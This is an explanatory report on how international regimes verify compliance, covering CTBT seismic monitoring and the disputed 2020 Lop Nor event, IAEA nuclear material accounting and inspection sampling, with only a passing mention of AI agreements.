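# How international bodies verify compliance: remote monitoring, on-site inspection and published peer review, with lessons for AI

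## What verification is and the three main ways of doing it

Verification means gathering information about a party's conduct and judging from it whether the party is keeping a commitment. States that agree to give up weapons, cut emissions or stop money laundering want to know whether the other parties are doing the same. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles by satellite. International organisations now check nuclear material and chemical plants and monitor compliance with the ban on nuclear tests, and other bodies review how countries police their banks or report their greenhouse gases. Most verification uses three methods: sensors record events from a distance, inspectors visit sites, and experts from other states review a country's laws and reports and publish what they find. People who draft agreements on artificial intelligence (AI)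 look to these methods as models.

### Monitoring, judging and responding

Monitoring is the information-gathering part of verification, before anyone judges compliance. Caughley's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a survey for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, divides verification into monitoring, analysing evidence that may point to a breach, and determining whether a breach has occurred. How other states respond to a breach is a separate matter, and UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC point out in their handbook, *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), that verification cannot replace enforcement.

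The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the steps in order. Inspectors from its Technical Secretariat visit a plant and work out how much of a listed chemical it received, consumed and sent out. If the figures leave doubts about compliance, the Secretariat informs the Executive Council, a committee of member states, which may ask the state to correct the problem. If the state refuses, the conference of all members can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. The international lawyer Bothe (2007), in *Verification of Disarmament Treaties*, finds this enforcement rather mild, except that a case can ultimately reach the Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action there.

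Different bodies often carry out the steps of verification. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, an international data centre in Vienna collects and analyses the signals, but member states make the final judgement about what caused them. Even if the instruments work perfectly, governments may disagree about the finding, or agree about it and do nothing.

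### What a check can find, and what it costs

Most regimes start from a declaration, a party's formal statement of its own sites, materials or activities. In an example from UNIDIR and VERTIC, a state declares 35,000 troops under a treaty that requires cuts of 10 per cent a year, so its declaration a year later should show 31,500. Verifiers then check the declared figures using inspections and sensors.

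A declaration also gives the state some control over the process, because routine inspectors visit the sites it lists. Iraq and North Korea pursued weapons programmes outside the facilities they had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspections, known as safeguards, check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Bothe recounts that the IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which requires fuller declarations and lets inspectors visit undeclared sites under certain conditions.

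Verification can miss a real violation, or raise a false alarm by mistaking an innocent event for one. IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme for a time while they audited the material Iraq had declared. In August 1997, analysts at first took a tremor near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya for a secret nuclear test, but better data showed it was an offshore earthquake. Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more violations but also produces more false alarms, so somebody has to screen the data before anyone makes an accusation.

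Detection probability is the chance that a check finds an existing violation. Suppose a treaty covers 100 declared plants, one of which makes a banned weapon. Inspectors visit ten plants a year at random and never overlook anything. They have a 10 per cent chance of finding the weapon in the first year and, if they choose again from all 100 plants each year, about a 41 per cent chance over five years (1 − 0.9⁵). If the weapon is in a plant that the state never declared, these visits cannot find it, however many years they continue.

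Verification can deter cheating even when detection is far from certain. A government considering cheating cannot know whether or when inspectors will find out, and UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that this uncertainty is a deterrent even when the level of verification is low, except when a government does not care who finds out.

The detection threshold is the smallest event or violation that a system can find with a stated reliability. For the CTBT's sensor network, it is an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the head of the treaty's organisation (Floyd, 2026, *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*). People disagree about how low a threshold should be. Caughley quotes the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who observed that most people accept some limit to detection if the breaches below it would be negligible, while others consider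 every breach intolerable and insist on total verifiability. Caughley expects the stricter standard to prevail if states ever abolish nuclear weapons, because nobody could accept a single state keeping a few bombs after all the others had destroyed theirs.

UNIDIR and VERTIC take the more relaxed view that verification is adequate if it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. An inspector who discovers missing plutonium a week after the bomb is ready, for example, would be too late to meet this test.

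Intrusiveness is how much a check reveals or disturbs beyond the fact it is meant to establish. An inspector looking for nerve agent in a chemical factory will normally see only lawful production, and may learn things a competitor would pay to know. The usual remedy is managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets, for instance by draping equipment, switching off certain computers or limiting inspectors to areas they pick at random. Reciprocity also limits intrusiveness, because a state that wants to search its rivals thoroughly must let them search it just as thoroughly.

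### The three methods

Remote monitoring is continuous observation by sensors, without an inspector on site. The largest treaty-based example is the CTBT's network. According to *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Chernenko's November 2026 interview with Floyd for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the network will have 337 stations and laboratories and is more than 90 per cent ready. They record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Russia hosts 32 of them and still sends their data to Vienna. Usage of "remote" varies. UNIDIR and VERTIC mostly reserve it for sensors at a distance, usually outside the country under observation, and class equipment inside a plant as continuous on-site monitoring. Once installed, a camera that films a uranium store and sends the pictures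 abroad does the same job as a distant sensor, but the host has to let someone install it and can later switch it off.

On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place under a party's control. Routine inspections follow a known framework and don't imply an accusation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party requests because it suspects another, so it is rare and contentious. The CTBT has no routine inspections. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), which reports on a six-week rehearsal, explains that a member could request a visit to the site of a suspected explosion only once the treaty is in force, and that the visit would need the Executive Council's approval.

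Peer review is the assessment of one state's laws and practice by experts from other states, using a common method. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, sends teams of such experts to its members and publishes their reports. Publication gives the method its force because other governments, banks and investors can act on what they read. By contrast, Bothe describes both routine and challenge procedures in arms inspection as strictly confidential, with the data staying in the secretariat unless doubts about compliance lead to a case being referred to a higher body. Environmental treaties resemble the FATF model more closely, as states report their own figures and a committee or team of experts examines them publicly.

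Most regimes combine methods because each source of information makes the others more useful. Inspectors use declarations to decide where to go. Seismic stations could narrow the search for a test site to an area a team can cover on foot. IAEA inspectors leave seals and cameras behind to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled items are between visits. A cheat then has to fool several systems at once without knowing how they work together.

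### National technical means

Powerful states also monitor each other's compliance with their own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. The phrase entered arms control with the first US–Soviet missile agreements of 1972, when US officials worried that open talk of satellite photography would disturb Moscow. UNIDIR and VERTIC call it a euphemism for every source available to a state, including intelligence services, and note that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it.

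Treaties can make this kind of monitoring easier. The 1972 agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and from deliberate concealment. The 1991 START I treaty went further by requiring each side, at the other's request, to open the roofs of its missile silos for a set time so that the other could count what was inside by satellite. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the two countries needed inspectors on the ground to check that.

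Few states own such equipment, which is a large part of the case for shared networks like the CTBT's. UNIDIR and VERTIC judged that even the United States could not match that network's seismic coverage without spending vastly more. Sharing national data creates its own problems. The United States gave satellite photographs to the United Nations commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s and made a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft available to it. The commission gained evidence it could not have collected alone, but a body that relies on one country's intelligence risks its impartiality, and the supplying country risks revealing how good its cameras are. Cheaper commercial imagery has since let private researchers do some of the same work.

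### Eight regimes compared

The regimes below differ as much in legal standing as in method. The CTBT dates from 1996 and has 179 parties. Its sensors are already running, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

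New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian nuclear forces, lost its verification before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Russia also halted the data exchanges that the treaty required, although both governments said they still observed the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that when the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

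The Biological Weapons Convention is in force but has never had inspectors. Negotiators came close to adopting a verification protocol in 2001, but the protocol failed, which Bothe attributes to resistance from the United States.

| Regime | What is checked | Main method | Who sees the results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT | Nuclear explosions | Remote monitoring; on-site inspection on request after entry into force | All 188 signatories | Not in force; monitoring network over 90 per cent ready |
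| IAEA safeguards | Use of civilian nuclear material and facilities | Declarations and on-site inspection, with seals and cameras | The IAEA and the inspected state; its Board of Governors if problems arise, then the Security Council | Operating under agreements with individual states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Destruction of chemical weapons; use of listed chemicals | Declarations and on-site inspection, routine or by challenge | The Technical Secretariat and the inspected state; the Executive Council if doubts arise | In force since 1997 |
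| New START | Deployed US and Russian warheads, missiles and bombers | On-site inspection, data exchanges and national technical means | The two governments | Expired 5 February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban on biological weapons | No routine checks; complaint to the Security Council | No inspection results exist | In force since 1975, without a verification body |
| FATF | Laws and practice against money laundering and terrorist financing | Peer review, including a visit | The public | Operating; a set of standards, not a treaty |
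| Montreal Protocol | Production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and of certain substitutes | National reports and committee review | The parties and the public | In force since 1989 |
| Paris Agreement | Greenhouse gas emissions and progress on national pledges | National reports and expert review | The public | In force since 2016; the United States left in January 2026 |

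### Why the evidence differs

These methods look for different things, so the kind of evidence on how well they work also differs. Analysts can check a record of an explosion against a known event. For example, North Korea announced its nuclear tests, and Floyd reports that the network detected all of them, including the smallest. The announcements make it possible to calculate a detection rate, but only for tests that a government chose to declare.

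Nobody can score inspectors on the share of hidden factories they find, because nobody has a list of the ones they missed. Researchers rely instead on case histories, which can mislead for years. Bothe notes that the Security Council's inspectors in Iraq after 1991 turned out to have found everything there was to find. Many people had believed that the inspections had failed and that Iraq still had banned weapons, and it took an invasion and a search of the whole country to settle the point. Organisers of trial inspections avoid this problem by planting the evidence themselves, so they know what the inspectors ought to find. The CTBT's organisation did this in Namibia in 2026. Peer review leaves a public record, so researchers can compare what countries did before and after a report appeared. For emissions, they can sometimes measure the gas in the air and compare it with what governments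 declared.

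## Seismic monitoring tested against known explosions

Diplomats were arguing over how well seismologists could detect violations of a test ban long before the CTBT. Seismologists could record an underground explosion from another continent, but they could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to investigate the doubtful cases, while the Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would spy. In the winter of 1962–63 the Soviet Union offered to accept up to three on-site inspections a year, and three automatic seismic stations, on its territory. The United States had reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven but would go no lower. They could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground.

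The number of on-site inspections needed depended on how many tremors seismologists could not identify. If they left dozens a year unexplained, a quota of seven inspections would settle only a few. Since 1963, seismologists have recorded more than a thousand nuclear explosions whose time and place they know, so they can now measure much of what the negotiators had to guess.

### The monitoring network

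The CTBT's sensor network, the International Monitoring System, will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. More than half of the stations are seismic. Fifty primary seismic stations detect events, and 120 auxiliary ones help analysts refine an event's location, depth and size. Another 11 stations record sound in the oceans, 60 record very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, 40 of which are also equipped to detect radioactive gases.

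The network depends on the governments that host and pay for it. In 2020 the US State Department complained that China was denying the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, access to Chinese seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, reports that the United States had not paid its 2026 contribution by August.

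### From ground motion to bulletin

The ground is always moving, so monitors must first pick a signal out of the noise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the international data centre in Vienna does this. Its software compares the average strength of ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and logs a detection when the ratio passes a preset level. Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over several kilometres. Adding the sensors' records together strengthens a real signal and averages out the noise. In theory the gain grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can pick up a signal four times weaker than one sensor can, though in practice the gain is somewhat smaller.

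A single earthquake produces detections at many stations, and on an ordinary day the stations record many earthquakes at once. The software therefore searches for the set of sources that best explains all the arrival times. Waves that reach one station 40 seconds before another, for example, can only have started from certain places. The software then produces an automatic list of events, each with a location, time and magnitude. Analysts review the list, discard false events and add ones the software missed. According to Kitov, about 60 per cent of the events in the final bulletin grew out of the automatic list. An event normally needs arrivals at three or more primary stations to enter the bulletin.

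This procedure catches nearly everything above a certain size and progressively less below it. Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, in a fairly regular proportion, so a shortage of small events in a catalogue shows how many the analysts are missing. Kitov applied this test to more than 5,000 events the centre located in and around western China between 2003 and 2025. The catalogue looked complete down to about magnitude 4.0, and below that the shortfall grew quickly.

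### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, which mostly produces compressional waves, the fast waves that reach a station first. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which produces stronger shear waves, which are slower and shake the ground from side to side. To tell explosions from earthquakes, analysts compare the strength of the compressional and shear waves. For larger events, they can also compare the compressional waves with the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface, because an earthquake usually produces bigger surface waves than an explosion of the same magnitude.

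Depth also helps distinguish earthquakes from explosions. Nobody can bury a bomb much more than a few kilometres down, so anything that starts 20 kilometres below the surface is natural. But depth is hard to measure for a small event. On 22 June 2020 a tremor shook Xinjiang in western China at 10:38 GMT. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the US Geological Survey's reading of magnitude 4.1 at a depth of 10 kilometres. The Vienna bulletin, as Kitov reports it, lists an event at the same minute with a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero.

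Records of old tests give seismologists a standard for comparison. Seismologists in Norway recorded four Chinese explosions between 1992 and 1994 and compared their signals in NORSAR's *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (1994). *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compares the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the same test site with those from past tests and past earthquakes. The waves looked more like those from the earthquakes, so an event of that size near a nuclear test site need not cause a diplomatic crisis.

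Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough conventional explosion shakes the ground in much the same way. Proof must come from radioactive material, especially isotopes of xenon, a gas that does not react with rock and can seep out through cracks. Stations downwind may detect the gas, and analysts use weather records to trace it towards its source. This process is slow and uncertain. After one test, NORSAR's *New nuclear test by North Korea* warned that up to 60 days could pass before any station detected a leak. If the gas stays underground, the stations cannot detect it at all.

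### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the power of an explosion from its magnitude. For one set off in close contact with hard rock, a common relation is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

where mb is the magnitude measured from compressional waves and Y is the yield in kilotons, or thousands of tonnes of TNT. The CTBTO's stated capability of about 500 tonnes is 0.5 kilotons. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.30, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.23, or about 4.2. That is just above the level at which Kitov found the catalogue for western China complete, so the two figures support each other.

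By the same relation, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes, roughly a hundredth of the stated capability. This estimate is rough. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude is not unusual for a small event and changes the yield by a factor of 2.5, so the yield could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 tonnes.

The relation also differs from place to place, because hot rock in the upper mantle absorbs more of the waves than cold rock does. Applying a relation worked out in Nevada, where the mantle is hot, to the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where it is colder, made Soviet tests look larger than they were. This error led to some of the accusations of cheating under a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. SWP recounts that such accusations and mutual distrust kept the treaty from entering into force until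 1990. In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure one explosion at each site directly, which gave both sides a known yield to calibrate against.

### Six announced tests

North Korea's six announced nuclear tests, all at Punggye-ri, have been the network's best trial. The network detected all six. The table gives the CTBTO's magnitudes and the yields calculated from them using the relation above.

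| Date | Magnitude | Yield from the relation (kilotons) | Radioactive gas that analysts linked to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 | Xenon in Canada, about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 | Xenon in Japan, about eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 | None confirmed |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | None confirmed |
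| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 | None confirmed |

About 20 seismic stations recorded the first test, in 2006, when the network was still under construction. The second test was recorded by 61 stations and the third by 94. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute that monitors nuclear tests, could show all six explosions on the records of a single station in Norway. The 2006 test is the strongest evidence of the network's sensitivity, because by this relation it was smaller than 500 tonnes. The stated capability is what the CTBTO is prepared to vouch for, and stations can sometimes detect smaller explosions.

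The radioactive evidence is much weaker. Analysts linked gas to only two of the six tests, not including the largest. Without the announcements, the other four would have had every seismic sign of a nuclear test but no physical proof that they were nuclear.

The tests also show that magnitude gives only a rough estimate of yield. For the 2017 explosion, NORSAR measured a magnitude of 5.8 and estimated 120 kilotons, using its own calibration. The US Geological Survey registered a magnitude of 6.3 (Phelan, 2026, *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*). Converting both magnitudes with the same formula gives yields of about 60 and 290 kilotons. This spread did little harm because nobody doubted that the explosion was a large nuclear test, but it would have made it harder to verify compliance with a treaty that capped yields, such as the 1974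 Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

The six successes are also a small sample of easy cases. All the explosions were at the same place, North Korea wanted the world to notice them, and as far as anyone knows it did nothing to weaken the signal. The site has since become harder to monitor, because analysts would have to distinguish any small new test from local earthquakes. Phelan writes that scientists have recorded 1,399 of these earthquakes since testing began there, far more than the region had seen before.

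### Searching below the threshold

Analysts can detect smaller events at sites where earlier explosions were recorded. Two explosions at the same site produce waves of nearly the same shape at a given station, because the waves pass through the same rock. An analyst can slide the record of an old event along new data and look for a match, even where the new signal is too weak for the ordinary detector. Kitov estimates that this lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, quotes a 2020 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that goes further, suggesting that with records from known test sites, the network could detect new underground explosions of a few tonnes or less.

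Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, used the method to check Lars-Erik De Geer's claim, based on traces of radioactivity, that North Korea carried out small secret tests in the spring of 2010. They searched the records of one station in north-eastern China for the five days that fitted De Geer's account and found no sign of an explosion. The method works best when somebody has already named a place and a date.

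### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled the explosion to hide it. Liang notes that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and said the United States was looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing.

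On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nor test site, 720 kilometres away, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. The station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's network. Yeaw saw very little chance that the event was anything except a single explosion, and ruled out mining and an earthquake.

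The CTBTO's own account changed. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February, in a statement published by the CTBTO (2026), he said it had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the size at which the network could identify a test, and nobody could establish their cause with confidence from those data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the second statement came more than ten days after the first. The two statements are compatible, because a weak signal at a single station would not normally reach the bulletin or be identified as a test. Still, the CTBTO's findings have to persuade rival governments, and it did not help its credibility by mentioning the events only after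 one of those governments had.

NORSAR examined the signal independently and found that its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as an explosion's would be. But Liang quotes the institute's caution that natural earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when the data come from one good station. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the institute could neither confirm nor deny a test.

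Location is a weak point in the American case. Analysts can locate a source by comparing arrival times at several stations. With only one array, they have to estimate the distance from the delay between the compressional and shear waves, and the direction from the order in which the wave crosses the sensors. At 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction moves the source by about 63 kilometres. Osugi puts the coordinates Floyd published well over 100 kilometres from the test site, and NORSAR said it could not determine the position precisely. The data are consistent with an event at the test site but are not enough to establish that it happened there.

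SWP makes the fullest public case that a test took place. It reads the two signals as an explosion in an underground chamber followed by the chamber's collapse, and says that national stations also recorded the event. But Floyd's two sets of coordinates are about 59 kilometres apart. If they are accurate, the second signal can't be the collapse of the same chamber, and if the error is large enough for both signals to share a location, the coordinates still aren't evidence of a collapse. The paper also cites a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes, reasons that muffling would put the true figure at hundreds of tonnes, and concludes that such a large explosion was probably nuclear. This argument is circular because the larger figure assumes that somebody muffled an explosion, which is the point in dispute. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

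The estimates of size at least agree on the order of magnitude. The relation given earlier yields about 5 tonnes, Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15, and Dando told NPR it was perhaps tens of tons. All three estimates assume an explosion in close contact with the rock. Dando added that a muffled explosion producing the same signal could have been perhaps hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a northern California group that explains earthquake and tsunami hazards, counts ten documented tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. The weakest of those would have produced ground motion about 140 times stronger than the disputed event did.

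Other evidence has not settled the matter. CSIS found nothing conclusive in satellite images of the site and no trace of an event there in the geological databases it searched. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material, though a small, well-sealed explosion might release none. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the US government had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

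Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June using the matching technique. With 76 past events as templates, he searched a wide area around Lop Nor and found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on the 22nd, where the official bulletin had only one. Most occurred in daytime, and he suspects they came from mines and other industry. The search shows how much activity occurs below the ordinary threshold, but it is a poor test of the American claim. The list was produced by software, and no analyst has reviewed it. The templates also came from a bulletin that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none of them was a known nuclear explosion. Kitov does not identify any of the 30 events as the alleged test.

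Five years after the event, the best-equipped institutions had the same few seconds of data and still disagreed about what they meant. Yeaw was certain, NORSAR was undecided, and the CTBTO said that the question was beyond its instruments. The network did not fail, because its operators never claimed it could identify an explosion this small. But a ban on every nuclear explosion includes those too small for the sensors to identify, so a government can make an accusation about such a test that nobody can prove or disprove.

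### Explosions of known size

Researchers can narrow that range by setting off explosions themselves. On 30 September 2026 the United States detonated chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site. According to NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency, the main purpose was to improve the detection of muffled explosions like the one it says China carried out in 2020. The team recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and added tracers to the charge to follow how gas escapes. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that China denies the 2020 test.

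In such an experiment the scientists know the size, place and exact time of the explosion, which they never do with a suspected secret test. They can run their computer models first and then check the predictions against the results. NNSA (2023) announced an earlier explosion in the same tunnel in October 2023, and Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024) gives its size as 16.3 tons of TNT. That is just above the top of NORSAR's range for the disputed event, so the series is producing reference data for explosions of the size where such data are scarcest. NNSA's announcement of the 2026 explosion gave neither its size nor any results. Data from Nevada will need adjusting before anyone applies them to China, as the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit showed.

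### On-site inspection under the treaty

The drafters of the CTBT expected cases that sensors could not resolve, and included a procedure for them in Article IV. A state that suspects a violation can first ask the other government to explain the event, either directly or through the organisation. Osugi thinks such consultations might well have cleared up the Lop Nor affair. To prevent confusion, states also voluntarily give notice of chemical explosions larger than 300 tonnes, such as big quarry blasts.

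A state that is not satisfied with an explanation can request an on-site inspection. It may base the request on network data, its own national technical means, or both. The request goes to the Executive Council, which will have 51 members and must decide within 96 hours. At least 30 members must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the Council approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, and the inspected state may not turn them away, although managed access applies.

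The inspectors then search an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. They look for the small aftershocks that follow an underground explosion, for radioactive gas in the soil and for disturbed ground. They have 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70 more, and they need its separate approval to drill. Their report goes to the member states to judge.

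Under these rules, the United States would have had difficulty choosing where to request an inspection after the June 2020 event. The two points that the CTBTO published are too far apart to fit inside one inspection area, and the test site lies well away from both. The United States would have had to pick a location, presumably using intelligence it has not released, and persuade 30 governments that it was the right one. It would also have had to act fast, because argon-37 loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. This gas is one of the most useful for inspectors because an explosion produces it in the surrounding rock. Practically none would have been left by the time the United States made its accusation, more than five and a half years later.

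The Council does not exist yet, and no government is obliged to let inspectors in until the treaty is in force. The organisation in Vienna operates the sensors and rehearses inspections under a provisional mandate, with the consent of participating countries. States can still offer access voluntarily. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four permanent members of the Security Council to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined, according to SWP.

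## On-site inspection: procedures and operating record

No inspector has ever visited a suspected test site under the CTBT, but inspectors have routinely visited declared sites under other agreements for decades. IAEA inspectors go to nuclear plants, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) go to chemical plants, and American and Russian officers used to check each other's missiles. How much a visit proves depends largely on how easily inspectors can count what was declared, and missiles are much easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid.

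### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards work much like a financial audit. Most countries without nuclear weapons have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material on their territory. Each state reports how much material it has and then every change. Operators divide each plant into accounting areas and measure all the nuclear material in each area, usually once a year. IAEA inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports and then measure some of the material themselves.

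The central calculation is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the amount present at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is what the operator measures at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. Its books should show 400 kg. If the operator measures only 394 kg, then 6 kg is unaccounted for.

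At most reactors, the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, so the difference between the recorded and physical inventory should be zero. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never get zero, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 0.2 per cent for a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

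Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how small an amount of plutonium matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 75 kg for less enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon.

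At a reprocessing plant that handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1 per cent is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. Suppose inspectors investigate whenever the gap exceeds 40 kg, twice the uncertainty. Measurement error alone would trigger an investigation about 2 per cent of the time. If somebody had stolen 8 kg, the chance would rise only to about 5 per cent. Even a theft of 40 kg, enough for five bombs by the IAEA's measure, would trigger no investigation half the time.

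The IAEA generally sets its tests to raise a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time, so 1,000 tests at compliant plants would produce about ten false alarms. Inspectors therefore cannot treat a discrepancy as proof of cheating and have to look for an innocent explanation first.

A thief has to hide the missing material only if the amount exceeds the measurement error. This could be done, for example, by overstating the amount thrown away as waste, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. The IAEA counters borrowing by inspecting both plants at the same time. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, its agreements also allow continuous inspection, so it doesn't have to rely on an annual balance.

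### Finding a theft in time

The IAEA must also decide how quickly it should detect a theft. It starts from the time a state would need to turn stolen material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming the factories and other components are ready.

| Stolen material | Time needed to make metal components |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | 1–3 weeks |
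| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months |

These times determine how often inspectors visit, so a store of plutonium needs more frequent visits than a plant that makes low-enriched fuel. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) cited its goal of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By the table's estimates, a state could have made uranium metal into bomb parts about three weeks before the month ended. For uranium in other forms, the gap is smaller or there is none.

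Some critics also consider the IAEA's significant quantities too large. In a paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council call the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and propose dividing them by about eight. This would lower the significant quantity of plutonium from 8 kg to roughly 1 kg. A competent weapons designer may well need less than 8 kg, but a stricter standard would greatly increase the inspectors' work.

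### Choosing which containers to open

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a store, so they measure a random sample. In a hypothetical store with 100 containers, each holding 1.6 kg of plutonium, a thief has to empty five to collect 8 kg. The inspectors open 20 containers at random.

The chance that the first container is intact is 95/100. If it is, the chance that the second is also intact is 94/99, and so on down to 76/81 for the twentieth. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives 0.319, so the inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of missing the theft and a 68 per cent chance of opening at least one empty container.

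In practice, the IAEA works backwards from the detection probability it wants, using the approximation

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where n is the number of containers to open, N is the total, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the smallest number of containers the thief would have to alter. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. For the store of 100 containers, the formula gives these sample sizes:

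| Wanted chance of detection | Containers to open if five are altered | Containers to open if one is altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 | 20 |
| 50 per cent | 13 | 50 |
| 90 per cent | 37 | 90 |

The last column also shows the effect of the critics' proposal for a significant quantity of 1 kg. A thief could get that much from a single container, so inspectors would have to open 90 containers instead of 37 to have a 90 per cent chance of detection.

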